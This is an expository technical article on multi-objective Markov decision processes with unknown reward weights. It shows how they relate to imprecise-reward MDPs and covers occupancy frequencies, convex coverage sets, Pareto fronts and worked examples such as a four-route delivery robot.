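# Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes as Decision Problems with Unknown Reward Weights

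## Background: vector rewards and rewards that are not fully known

A multi-objective Markov decision process (MOMDP) models a sequence of decisions with several objectives. Each step earns a separate reward for each objective. A bus network, for instance, might earn one reward for short journeys and another for clean air. An imprecise-reward Markov decision process (IRMDP) has a single reward, but the planner knows only the limits within which it lies. MOMDPs grew out of work on conflicting objectives, and IRMDPs out of the trouble people have in putting numbers on what they want. If a user's trade-off between the objectives is a weighted sum whose weights are not yet known, the MOMDP also has a single reward that the planner knows only in part.

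### Markov decision processes and policies

Both models extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice under uncertainty. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward r(s, a) for each state and action, a distribution p₀ over starting states and, usually, a discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

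A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, classifies policies by the information they use. A history-dependent policy may use every state and action so far. A Markovian policy uses only the current state and the time step, and a stationary policy uses only the current state. Each kind can be deterministic, always choosing the same action given the same information, or stochastic, choosing actions at random with specified probabilities. Simpler policies have practical advantages, since a history-dependent policy may need a long memory and a stochastic one can be hard to defend. Grand-Clément points out that if a hospital used a stochastic policy, a random number generator would partly determine a patient's treatment.

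The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return, the average over all possible courses of events of

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. By a classical theorem, an MDP with finitely many states and actions has an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary. So when there is a single known reward, a policy cannot do better by using memory or randomness. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, does not change which policies are optimal.

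### Occupancy frequencies

A policy's return is a function of the probabilities with which it picks its actions, and this function contains products of those probabilities, such as the chance of turning left now times the chance of turning left at the next corner. Grand-Clément notes that the function need not be concave, so maximizing it directly is not, in general, an easy convex optimization problem.

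A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy frequency f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s:

f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

Discounting keeps all the sums finite, so one may take the expectation step by step and then collect the terms that belong to the same state and action:

V = Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) r(s, a) = Σₛₐ f(s, a) r(s, a) = r · f

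Here r and f are lists with one entry for each state-action pair, and r · f is their inner product. A policy's f does not depend on the reward, so the policy's value is linear in the reward.

For example, a pump might have one state and two actions, run and rest, with γ = 0.9. A policy that alternates, starting with run, has discounted frequencies f(run) = 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … ≈ 5.26 and f(rest) ≈ 4.74. If the reward is 2 for running and −1 for resting, the policy's value is about 5.8. If the reward for resting turns out to be −2, the value drops to about 1, and f does not have to be recomputed. A stationary policy that runs the pump with probability 0.53 at every step has the same frequencies (up to rounding), so it has the same value under every reward.

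That last fact is general. In every state s′, the frequencies of any policy satisfy

Σₐ f(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛₐ P(s′ | s, a) f(s, a)

In words, the discounted time in a state equals the chance of starting there plus the discounted flow into it. The nonnegative f that meet these conditions form a polytope, a region with flat sides and finitely many corners. Grand-Clément shows that every point in it corresponds to some stationary policy, found by dividing f(s, a) by the sum of f over all actions in state s. The corners correspond to the deterministic stationary policies. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, which is another way to see why a deterministic stationary policy suffices for any single reward.

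These conditions do not involve the reward, so a planner who does not know the reward can still describe everything that policies can achieve. Not knowing the transition probabilities would be a much worse problem, because the polytope itself would then be uncertain.

### Vector rewards

An MOMDP is an MDP in which the reward is a vector with one component per objective. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, define the value vector of a policy as the expected discounted total of each objective. Each component is an ordinary return, equal to rᵢ · f, where rᵢ is the reward for objective i, so the value vector is linear in f. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* (2026) uses the same map for problems with a fixed number of steps, where it takes the polytope of frequencies to a lower-dimensional polytope of expected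 totals.

This definition requires all objectives to share the same transition probabilities. Grand-Clément also considers collections of MDPs whose transitions differ. For these, even maximizing the unweighted average of two returns is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

Value vectors, unlike single numbers, cannot always be ranked. If one policy is better for journey times and another for air quality, we cannot tell from their value vectors alone which is better overall. A scalarization function makes the policies comparable by turning each value vector into one number. Linear scalarization uses a weighted sum, w · V, where the weights w are nonnegative and add up to one. Each weight is how much a unit of that objective counts for the user. Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mine that yields several minerals. The value vector holds the expected kilos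 of each mineral, the weights are the (normalized) prices per kilo, and the weighted sum is the expected worth of the minerals.

*Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes weighted sums as ubiquitous and uses them because they are simple to compute and easy to interpret, but notes that they cannot express a strict priority of one objective over another. Some preferences are nonlinear, and no choice of weights captures them.

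Engineers commonly combine the rewards into one and adjust it until the behaviour looks right. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives several reasons to keep the vector instead. The engineer tries a handful of combinations and stops at the first acceptable one, which may be far from the best. The effects of an adjustment are hard to foresee, since doubling the reward for electricity need not double the electricity. The engineer also makes trade-offs that others should make, such as a government weighing irrigation against flood risk at a reservoir. A combined reward also makes behaviour hard to explain. A robot with one reward could explain breaking a vase only by reporting that swerving would have lowered its score by 3.451, whereas with separate objectives it could report that swerving would have raised the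 risk of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point.

Their practical evidence is weaker than their argument. They compare two studies of a wet clutch, a device that has to engage quickly and smoothly. The earlier study used one hand-made reward and got acceptable results, and the later one tried several utility functions and found better policies. This shows that the first reward was a poor guess. But an engineer could try several scalar rewards in turn without any multi-objective methods, so the case for vector rewards depends mainly on who should make the trade-off, and when.

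### Rewards known only within limits

The IRMDP is motivated by the difficulty of specifying rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, give three reasons why this is difficult. People find it very hard to say precisely how strongly they prefer one thing to another. An MDP needs a reward for every state and action, and there may be thousands of them. People also easily confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-term value, so a state can seem good only because it can lead to good states. Transition probabilities are easier to specify because they can be estimated from data and are often the same for different users. Rewards vary from person to person and, except in a few special settings, can't be observed directly.

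They propose planning with a set of feasible reward functions instead of a single one. The set contains every reward function that fits what the planner knows so far. This knowledge may come from an expert's bounds, a user's answers to questions, or observations of someone's behavior. Learning rewards from behavior is an active field called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) works with sets of feasible rewards when the observed person does not act optimally. Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, call a model with a set of feasible rewards an imprecise-reward MDP, while Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, call it a "reward-uncertain MDP".

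The feasible set is normally a bounded polytope, {r : Ar ≤ b}. Each row of A, with its entry in b, is one linear inequality. For example, "the penalty for resting the pump is between 1 and 2" takes two rows, and "a crash is at least ten times as bad as a delay" takes one. The value of the alternating pump ranges from about 1 to about 5.8, and because value is linear in the reward, these extremes occur at corners of the feasible set. In general the polytope has one dimension for each state-action pair. Oh and Kim remark that it can have far fewer when the reward is a combination of a few basis functions, and the objectives of an MOMDP are a natural choice of basis.

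The set of feasible rewards comes without probabilities, so the planner cannot maximize the average return over it. Regan and Boutilier instead use minimax regret, which minimizes the most the policy could lose compared with the best policy for the true reward.

By convention, the policy does not observe the rewards it collects, so it cannot learn the true reward function by acting. Grand-Clément illustrates this with one state and two actions. One action gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0, but the planner does not know which is which. If the policy cannot observe its rewards, the best worst-case strategy is to choose each action with equal probability, which guarantees an expected return of 5 when γ = 0.9. If it can observe them, it can try one action at random and identify the better one after a single step, for an expected return of 9.5. The two guarantees are equal if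 the feasible set also contains every mixture of the two reward functions, as a polytope would. Both actions might then give a reward of exactly 1/2, in which case observing the rewards would not help, so the guarantee is 5 either way.

### When the weights are missing

The reward hypothesis of the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton holds that all goals amount to maximizing the expected sum of a single scalar signal, which would make vector rewards unnecessary. Roijers and colleagues answer that turning an MOMDP into an ordinary MDP requires choosing a scalarization function and then building an MDP whose returns add up to the scalarized value. They describe three scenarios in which at least one of these steps can fail.

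In the unknown weights scenario, the weights become known only after planning. For example, a transport authority wants short journeys and little pollution. Both can be priced, because economists can estimate the cost of lost working time and the authority has to buy pollution credits. But the price of credits changes daily, and computing a new plan for the whole network every day takes too long. The authority can instead compute a convex coverage set in advance, which is a set of policies that contains an optimal one for every possible price, and look up the right policy each morning.

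In the decision support scenario, nobody states the weights. For example, a new railway line would shorten journeys but spoil a view, and the committee members deciding on it disagree. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that one could estimate the value of the view from the fall in nearby house prices, but they argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs is often harder than choosing among real alternatives. They conclude that the planning algorithm should, as before, discard the policies that no weights would make optimal, and that the committee should choose from the rest.

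In the known weights scenario, the weights are available from the start, so a problem with a linear scalarization can be solved as an ordinary MDP. The scenario is interesting only when the scalarization is nonlinear, because returns may then no longer be additive over time and the best policy may have to be stochastic or non-stationary.

Hayes and colleagues keep these scenarios, replace "weights" with "utility function" in their names, and add three more. In the first, the system questions the user while it learns. In the second, the user's preferences change over time. In the third, the user reviews the chosen policy before it runs and can revise the choice. Recent work on learning mostly addresses the case where the weights are unknown. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains one policy that takes the weights as an input, because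 the user's preference is unavailable during training.

### A delivery robot with four routes

In a small example, a delivery robot must take one of four routes. Each route's outcome is certain, and the user cares about how many parcels the robot delivers and how many units of battery it has left.

| Route | Parcels delivered | Battery units left |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 7 |
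| D | 0 | 10 |

Each route is a deterministic policy, and its row in the table is its value vector. The user's trade-off is a weighted sum with weight w on parcels and 1 − w on battery, for some w between 0 and 1. Which routes are worth considering while w is unknown, and which one should the robot take if it has to leave before it learns w?

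## How each model translates into the other

The robot's user has one reward function in mind, but the planner knows only that it combines parcels and battery. With weight w on parcels, the four routes are worth

A: 12w, B: 5 + 3w, C: 7 − 4w, D: 10 − 10w

As w goes from 0 to 1, this list of four numbers moves in a straight line from (0, 5, 7, 10), where only the battery counts, to (12, 8, 3, 0), where only the parcels count. So the MOMDP with an unknown weight is also an IRMDP, and its feasible set is a line segment.

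### From weights to a set of rewards

In general, write each objective's reward as a column of numbers, one for each state-action pair, and put the d columns side by side in a matrix Φ. With |S| states and |A| actions, Φ has |S||A| rows. A weight vector w then gives the scalar reward Φw, whose entry for state s and action a is w₁r₁(s, a) + … + w_d r_d(s, a). A policy's value is the inner product of its occupancy frequencies f with the reward, so

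f · (Φw) = (Φᵀf) · w = V · w

where Φᵀ is Φ with rows and columns exchanged. The left side is the policy's value in the IRMDP when the true reward is Φw. The right side is the weighted sum of its value vector in the MOMDP. They are equal for every policy and every w, so the two models have the same optimal policies and the same regrets.

It also makes no difference when the planner applies the weights. Weng (2017), in *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, distinguishes three places to do it: on the rewards before planning, on the total rewards of each possible course of events, or on the value vector at the end. A weighted sum gives the same solutions in all three places because weighting before or after summing and averaging gives the same result. With a nonlinear function, the solutions generally depend on where it is applied.

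If the planner knows only that w lies in a weight set W, the feasible rewards are {Φw : w ∈ W}. A linear map takes a polytope to a polytope, so this is an ordinary feasible set for an IRMDP. It has at most d − 1 dimensions because the weights sum to one. With 100 states, 5 actions and three objectives, a reward function is a list of 500 numbers, but if the planner knows nothing about the weights, the possible rewards form only a triangle whose corners are the rewards of the three objectives.

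Suppose the planner instead had a separate interval for each of the 500 numbers. The feasible set would then be a 500-dimensional box with 2⁵⁰⁰ corners, and it would include rewards that no weight produces. For the robot, A could range from 0 to 12, B from 5 to 8, C from 3 to 7 and D from 0 to 10. The box would therefore include a reward of 0 for A, 5 for B, 7 for C and 0 for D, which makes C the best route. No weight produces this reward, because A is worth 0 only when w = 0 and D is worth 0 only when w = 1. Regan and Boutilier report that IRMDPs generally have so many nondominated policies that working with the whole set stops being much help, which is a good reason to use any structure the rewards have.

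A drawback of shared weights is that the planner can no longer reason about each state separately. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states in which only the first step counts (γ = 0). In state s₀ the better action earns 1 − t. In state s₁ a safe action earns 0 and a risky one earns 2t − 1. The planner knows only that t is between 0 and 1, so this is a two-objective problem with weights 1 − t and t. If the process always starts in s₁, the safe action gives the best guarantee, which is 0. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the planner does better to take the risky action in s₁ half the time. A low t is bad for the risky action but good in s₀, so the two risks partly cancel, and the guaranteed average rises from 0 to 1/4. If the rewards instead varied in independent intervals, the worst case would be the lowest reward everywhere, and the planner could solve an ordinary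 MDP with those rewards.

### From unknown rewards to objectives

An MDP with unknown rewards can be translated into a multi-objective MDP by counting how often a policy receives each reward value. Weng and Zanuttini (2013), in *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards*, consider rewards whose order is known but whose numerical values are not, and question a user about the values during planning. One can give each unknown value its own objective, with a reward of 1 whenever the policy receives that value and 0 otherwise. Each component of the value vector is then the expected discounted number of times the policy receives the corresponding value. Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration*, describe such a vector as a bag of rewards.

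Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy (2016), in *Solving MDPs with Unknown Rewards Using Nondominated Vector-Valued Functions*, drop the assumption about the order and add a component for rewards that the planner does know. If the unknown values are λ₁, …, λ_{d−1}, the vector reward for a state-action pair is

- the unit vector with a 1 in place j, if the pair earns the unknown value λⱼ;
- (0, …, 0, x), if the pair earns a known reward x.

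The weights are (λ₁, …, λ_{d−1}, 1), and the inner product of the weights with the vector reward gives back the original reward.

Alizadeh and colleagues give the example of a person who divides their time between their hometown and the beach, with activities that include swimming, biking, reading and going to an exhibition. The planner knows that a "sportive" activity is worth λ₁ and an "artistic" one λ₂, but does not know the values of these weights. Biking therefore has the vector reward (1, 0) and the exhibition (0, 1). Suppose both are possible in the hometown and γ = 0.9. Biking every day has the value vector (10, 0), while alternating between the two, starting with biking, has (5.26, 4.74). The first policy is better by 4.74(λ₁ − λ₂), so the planner only has to ask whether the person prefers sport to art. In their paper, the possible weights form a unit square, and the answer removes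 the half on one side of the diagonal.

The pump from the previous section needs a small adjustment because its unknown reward is negative. Running earns 2, and resting earns between −2 and −1. We write the reward for resting as −2 + λ, with λ between 0 and 1, so running has the vector reward (0, 2) and resting has (1, −2). The alternating policy has the value vector (4.74, 1.05), so its value is 4.74λ + 1.05, which ranges from about 1 to 5.8, as before.

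Every IRMDP can be translated this way, because each state-action pair can have its own objective. But then the value vector is just the list of occupancy frequencies, apart from the known component, and the translation is no help. It is useful when a few unknown values recur across many states. Another option is to use the corners of the feasible set as the objectives. Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, so the weights are nonnegative and add up to one without any adjustment. The pump's feasible set has two corners and needs two objectives, but the 500-dimensional box would need 2⁵⁰⁰.

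When counts are used as objectives, more is not always better, because a policy can have a higher count by earning the worst reward more often. Weng shows how to fix this when the order x₁ < x₂ < … < x_d is known. Each component then counts how often the policy earns xᵢ or better, and the weights become x₁, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₂ and so on. Suppose one policy has counts of (3, 3, 4) for poor, fair and good outcomes and another has (2, 3, 5). Neither policy's counts are at least as high as the other's in every component. The "or better" counts are (10, 7, 4) and (10, 8, 5), so the second policy is better for any three values in that order.

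Weng extends the method to users who can rank only whole sequences of events. In navigation, for example, comparing two trips may be easier than comparing two turns. If the user ranks d trips whose count vectors are linearly independent, a change of basis expresses every reward in terms of the values of those trips. The new weights are the value of the worst trip and the differences in value between consecutively ranked trips, so they are all nonnegative if the worst trip's value is at least zero.

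### Parts of the weights that do not matter

The weights of Alizadeh and colleagues do not add up to one, but dividing them by their sum fixes this. Rescaling w only rescales the reward, so the optimal policies stay the same. For the pump, dividing the weights (λ, 1) by 1 + λ gives a first weight between 0 and 1/2. In the example of sport and art, the planner knows no reward exactly, so only the ratio of the weights matters. Someone with weights (0.2, 0.4) makes the same choices as someone with (0.4, 0.8). When a reward is known, it serves as a unit of measurement for the others.

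Rescaling w does change regret, because it multiplies every loss by the same factor. Minimax regret compares losses under different weight vectors, so rescaling each vector by a different amount can change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Before computing it, the planner should decide what a unit of loss means, for instance by keeping the weight of the known component at 1.

Part of w, as well as its scale, may be irrelevant to the choice of policy. The choice between two policies with value vectors V and V′ depends only on w · (V − V′). We can split w into a part in the span of the differences between achievable value vectors and a part orthogonal to all of those differences. The orthogonal part contributes zero to every comparison, so the user's choices between policies give no information about it, and planning does not require it.

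Suppose the robot starts with 10 units of battery and its designer adds a third objective, the number of units used, counted as a negative reward. The value vectors become (12, 0, −10), (8, 5, −5), (3, 7, −3) and (0, 10, 0). Any two vectors differ by the same amount in their second and third components. Moving weight from "battery left" to "battery used" therefore changes the value of every route equally, and the planner needs only the sum of the two weights. This depends on the particular MDP, because if the robot could recharge on the way, battery used would no longer determine battery left, and the planner would need to know each weight separately.

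The transition probabilities can make an objective irrelevant in a less obvious way. Take any function h of the state and define an objective with the reward

h(s) − γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) h(s′)

This reward can vary from step to step, but every policy earns the same total, Σₛ p₀(s) h(s), as we can see by multiplying the flow condition for the occupancy frequencies by h(s′) and adding over all states. The weight of this objective therefore doesn't affect which policy is best. Weng's counts contain a simpler case. Every outcome is at least as good as the worst one, so the first "or better" count is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, and its weight x₁ is irrelevant. Gilbert and colleagues therefore set the lowest reward to 0. They also set the highest to 1, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change which policies are best. With k reward levels, k − 2 unknown numbers remain.

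A planner may already know enough that it doesn't need more information. Alizadeh and colleagues need not ask the user to compare two policies with value vectors V and V′ if w · (V − V′) has the same sign for every w in the weight set. Similarly, Regan and Boutilier point out that transition probabilities and bounds on the rewards can prove some regions of the state space worse than others, in which case the planner has little use for exact rewards in the worse regions.

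### Different discount factors and different transitions

The translation requires a user who cares about expected totals and whose weights stay fixed. If the weights change while the policy is running, Roijers and colleagues prefer to call them dynamic rather than unknown. A well-known argument for weighted sums of expected totals is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It assumes that the preferences for each objective and the overall preference all obey the standard axioms of expected utility, and that two options are equally good overall whenever they are equally good on every objective. The overall value must then be a weighted sum of the separate values, plus a constant.

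The theorem does not require the objectives to share a discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows what goes wrong when discount factors differ. In its example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play gives a reward of 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9. Both objectives have weight 1.

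| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It keeps putting off work and ends up with the worst of the four plans.

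No ordinary MDP with this single state can represent the agent's preferences. Such an MDP always has an optimal policy that takes the same action every day, so playing once and then working could not be better than both playing forever and working forever. The derivation fails because the occupancy frequencies depend on the discount factor, so each objective now needs its own f, and the weighted sum is no longer the inner product of one f with one reward.

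Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. If the discount factors may differ, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can both satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and ensure that the preferences held today about tomorrow's choices match those held tomorrow. Such a reward is possible when the discount factors are equal.

Multiplying each weight by its objective's discount factor after every step solves this problem. After one day of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. To track these factors, Pitis adds one number per objective to the state. Each current weight is then a known multiple of its initial weight, so the reward is again linear in the unknown initial weights and the translation applies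 to the enlarged MDP. However, the agent must follow the first day's preferences on all later days. Pitis thinks this is a poor rule over long periods, because preferences change and later generations may want something else.

Another problem is that when the weights are over models with different transition probabilities, the best policy may need memory. Grand-Clément gives an example with γ = 1/2 and two models. In the first model, action a₁ leaves the starting state with a return of 1, while a₂ stays there and earns nothing. In the second, a₂ leaves with a return of 4, while a₁ stays and earns nothing. With equal weights on the two models, the best stationary policy always takes a₂ and averages (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A policy with memory can take a₂ first and switch to a₁ if it is still in the starting state, which averages (1/2 + 4)/2 = 2.25.

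The second policy does better because an agent that gets stuck after a₂ learns that the first model is the true one. The weights act here like probabilities of two hypotheses, which the agent can test by acting. With shared transition probabilities, the agent can't test hypotheses this way, because the states it visits carry no information about what the user wants.

### Additive reward models

So far the planner has known Φ, that is, how much of each objective every action earns. Often nobody has written this down. A state may consist of several variables, and the user may be unsure both how good each value of a variable is and how much the variable matters. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, consider problems of this kind in which the reward is a sum of separate terms. Boutilier, in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of lecture slides,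 writes such a sum as

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ)

Each vᵢ is a local value function, which gives 0 to the worst value of attribute i and 1 to the best. The scaling factors λᵢ are nonnegative and add up to one. In the slides, a car gets 1.0 for being red, 1.0 for having two doors and 0.7 for its 280-horsepower engine. With scaling factors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, its utility is 0.85. Three colours, four body types and three engines make 36 possible cars. Rating them one by one would take 34 numbers, with the best car fixed at 1 and the worst at 0. The additive form takes four local values and two scaling factors, six numbers in all, since the third factor follows from the other two.

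If the local value functions are known, they are the columns of Φ, and the scaling factors are the weights. Researchers working on IRMDPs thus independently arrived at the MOMDP with unknown weights while looking for structure that would make rewards easier to specify. Regan and Boutilier developed exact and approximate algorithms for robust planning with imprecise rewards and tested them on problems in autonomic computing (computer systems that manage themselves) and assistive technology.

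If the local values are also unknown, the reward contains products of unknowns, and the feasible set need not be a polytope. One solution is to treat each product λᵢvᵢ(xᵢ) as a single unknown with its own unit vector, which requires ten objectives in the car example. Boutilier describes the classical alternative of learning the local values by asking about one attribute at a time, then asking about whole outcomes to find the scaling factors.

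A scaling factor measures the importance of going from an objective's worst value to its best, whereas a weight in an MOMDP measures the importance of one unit. A designer who confuses the two will get the user's trade-off wrong. The robot's parcels range from 0 to 12 and its battery from 0 to 10, so equal weights correspond to scaling factors of about 0.55 and 0.45.

According to Boutilier, the additive form exists exactly when the user is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginal probabilities for each attribute. Suppose one lottery gives a red two-door car or a blue four-door car with equal chances, and another gives a red four-door car or a blue two-door car. In both, each colour and each number of doors has a probability of one half. Someone who likes small cars red and large cars blue will prefer the first lottery, and no scaling factors can represent that preference.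 The designer can instead treat colour and doors as one attribute with its own local value function. The reward is then linear in its unknowns again, but there are more unknowns to find.

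## The policies that could be optimal for some weights

Three of the robot's four routes are worth keeping while w, the weight on parcels, is unknown. The table gives the value of each route at several weights.

| w | A | B | C | D | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 | 10 | D |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 6.2 | 8 | D |
| 5/13 ≈ 0.385 | 4.62 | 6.15 | 5.46 | 6.15 | B and D |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | 5 | B |
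| 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 4.78 | 4.44 | A and B |
| 0.8 | 9.6 | 7.4 | 3.8 | 2 | A |
| 1 | 12 | 8 | 3 | 0 | A |

Plotted against w, each route's value is a straight line. D falls steeply, C falls more gently, B rises gently and A rises steeply. D and B cross at w = 5/13, where 10 − 10w = 5 + 3w, and B and A cross at w = 5/9, where 5 + 3w = 12w. So D is optimal for w up to 5/13, B from 5/13 to 5/9, and A above 5/9.

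C is never optimal. It is worth more than D only if w > 1/2 and more than B only if w < 2/7, and no w satisfies both. It comes closest at w = 5/13, where it falls short by 9/13, or about 0.69. A fair coin toss between B and D is also better than C, because it gives on average 4 parcels and 7.5 units of battery, which is more of both. For any w, the better of B and D is worth at least as much as the toss, and therefore more than C.

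### The shape of the optimal value

Write V\*(w) for the value of the best policy when the weights are w. For each w, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal, and an MDP with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many of these. Therefore

V\*(w) = max over deterministic stationary policies π of w · V^π

Each w · V^π is linear in w, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear. It is also convex. Suppose w lies between two weight vectors, w = λu + (1 − λ)u′ with λ between 0 and 1, and let V be the value vector of the best policy for w. Then

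V\*(w) = λ(u · V) + (1 − λ)(u′ · V) ≤ λV\*(u) + (1 − λ)V\*(u′)

because no policy can do better than V\*(u) at u or V\*(u′) at u′.

Because V\* is convex, learning the weights before choosing a policy never lowers the average return. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot's user cares only about parcels or only about battery. If the robot sees the result before choosing a route, it earns 12 or 10, an average of 11. If it has to choose before seeing the result, its best choice is route B, which averages 6.5, the value of V\* at w = 1/2.

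According to Roijers and colleagues, White and Kim used this reading of the weights as probabilities in 1980 to translate the MOMDP into a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the whole state and keeps a probability distribution over what it might be. In White and Kim's translation, the hidden part of the state is which objective is the true one, and the weights are the probabilities. The agent's observations give it no information about the hidden part, so the probabilities never change. Optimal values in POMDPs are piecewise linear and convex for the same reason as in MOMDPs, and several algorithms for computing the set of useful policies come from POMDP research.

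A policy with value vector V is optimal for weights w exactly when w · (V − V′) ≥ 0 for every other value vector V′. Each of these conditions is a linear inequality in w, so the weights for which the policy is optimal form a polytope, which is an interval when there are two objectives. If a policy is optimal for two weight vectors, it is also optimal for every weighted average of them.

### Coverage sets and the Pareto front

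Roijers and colleagues base their solution sets on what the user needs. For a given type of scalarization function, they define the undominated set as all the policies that are optimal for at least one weight vector w. A coverage set is any subset of it that still contains an optimal policy for every w. When the scalarization is linear, they call the undominated set the convex hull and the coverage set a convex coverage set (CCS).

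If the planner knows only that the user never prefers less of an objective, it needs a weaker test, Pareto dominance. A policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of all policies that no other policy Pareto-dominates. A Pareto coverage set is a subset of the front that contains, for every policy, either one with the same value vector or one that Pareto-dominates it.

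For the robot, the convex hull is {A, B, D}, which is also the only CCS. The Pareto front contains all four routes if the robot cannot randomize between them. C delivers more parcels than D and saves more battery than A or B, so it can still appeal to a user whose preferences are not a weighted sum of the two objectives.

The convex hull is unique, but there can be many CCSs, because policies can tie. A fifth route with 4 parcels and 7.5 units of battery would be optimal at w = 5/13, so it would belong to the convex hull. But B and D are also optimal there, so a CCS could leave the fifth route out. If the robot may choose between routes at random, every random mixture of B and D is optimal at w = 5/13, so the convex hull contains infinitely many policies, but {A, B, D} is still a CCS.

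Roijers and colleagues expect the difference to be small in many problems with deterministic stationary policies, but an example adapted from *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* shows that it can be very large. Suppose the process moves to one of ten states, with probabilities 1/1023, 2/1023, 4/1023 and so on up to 512/1023, and in each state the agent gives one unit of reward to one of two objectives. The 1,024 deterministic policies all have different value vectors because no two subsets of these probabilities have the same sum. The two components of every value vector add up to the same total, so no policy Pareto-dominates another, and all of them tie at w = 1/2. The Pareto front and the convex hull therefore both contain all 1,024 policies, but the policy that always rewards the first objective and the policy that always rewards the second are enough to form a CCS.

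The name "convex hull" is misleading, because in geometry a convex hull has corners in every direction. As Roijers and colleagues note, the MOMDP literature keeps only the part that is optimal for some allowed weights. C is a corner of the region spanned by the robot's four value vectors, but no allowed weights make it optimal. It would be the best route for someone with weights of −1 on parcels and −1.1 on battery, who wants few deliveries and an empty battery. *Lossless First-Action Menus for Linear-Reward Planning* allows negative weights and proves that the smallest CCS then has exactly one policy for each corner, which for the robot would mean all four routes.

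*Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the CCS as a set of returns instead of policies and describes it as a subset of the Pareto front, which is not always true if weights can be zero. For example, if the robot had another route with 12 parcels and 1 unit of battery left, that route would Pareto-dominate A, but A would still be optimal at w = 1. A planner should break such ties in favor of the policy that does better on the other objectives.

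Allowing stochastic policies makes the Pareto front infinite in most problems but easier to describe. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) show in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that the front is then part of the surface of the polytope of achievable value vectors, provided the process can start in any state. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) uses the same model and defines a Pareto coverage set as policies whose value vectors make up the whole front. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019) point out in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* that one can build such a set from a CCS of deterministic stationary policies. With two objectives, it is enough to randomly mix neighboring corners, such as B and D. Three or more objectives require more care, because Li and colleagues found corners where an edge belongs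 to the front but none of the adjoining flat faces does.

Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs a Pareto coverage set instead of a CCS only if the user's preferences may be nonlinear and the policy must be deterministic. They had not seen this conclusion stated before, and the Pareto front is still the usual solution concept for problems with several objectives.

They also warn that whether a policy belongs to a coverage set can depend on where the process starts. With weighted sums, the probabilities of starting in each state matter only when some are zero. If all are positive, a policy is optimal for w only if it is optimal from every state. If some are zero, the policy may never reach certain states, and its actions there do not affect whether it is optimal.

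### Nondominated policies

Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, define the corresponding set for IRMDPs. A policy with occupancy frequencies f is nondominated if there is a feasible reward r such that f · r ≥ f′ · r for every other policy's frequencies f′. If the feasible rewards are Φw for w in a weight set W, then f · Φw = w · V, and the condition becomes

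w · V ≥ w · V′ for some w in W and every V′

When W contains all possible weights, the nondominated policies of the IRMDP are the convex hull of the MOMDP, because the two sets have the same definition. When W is smaller, they are the policies in the convex hull that are optimal for some weights in W.

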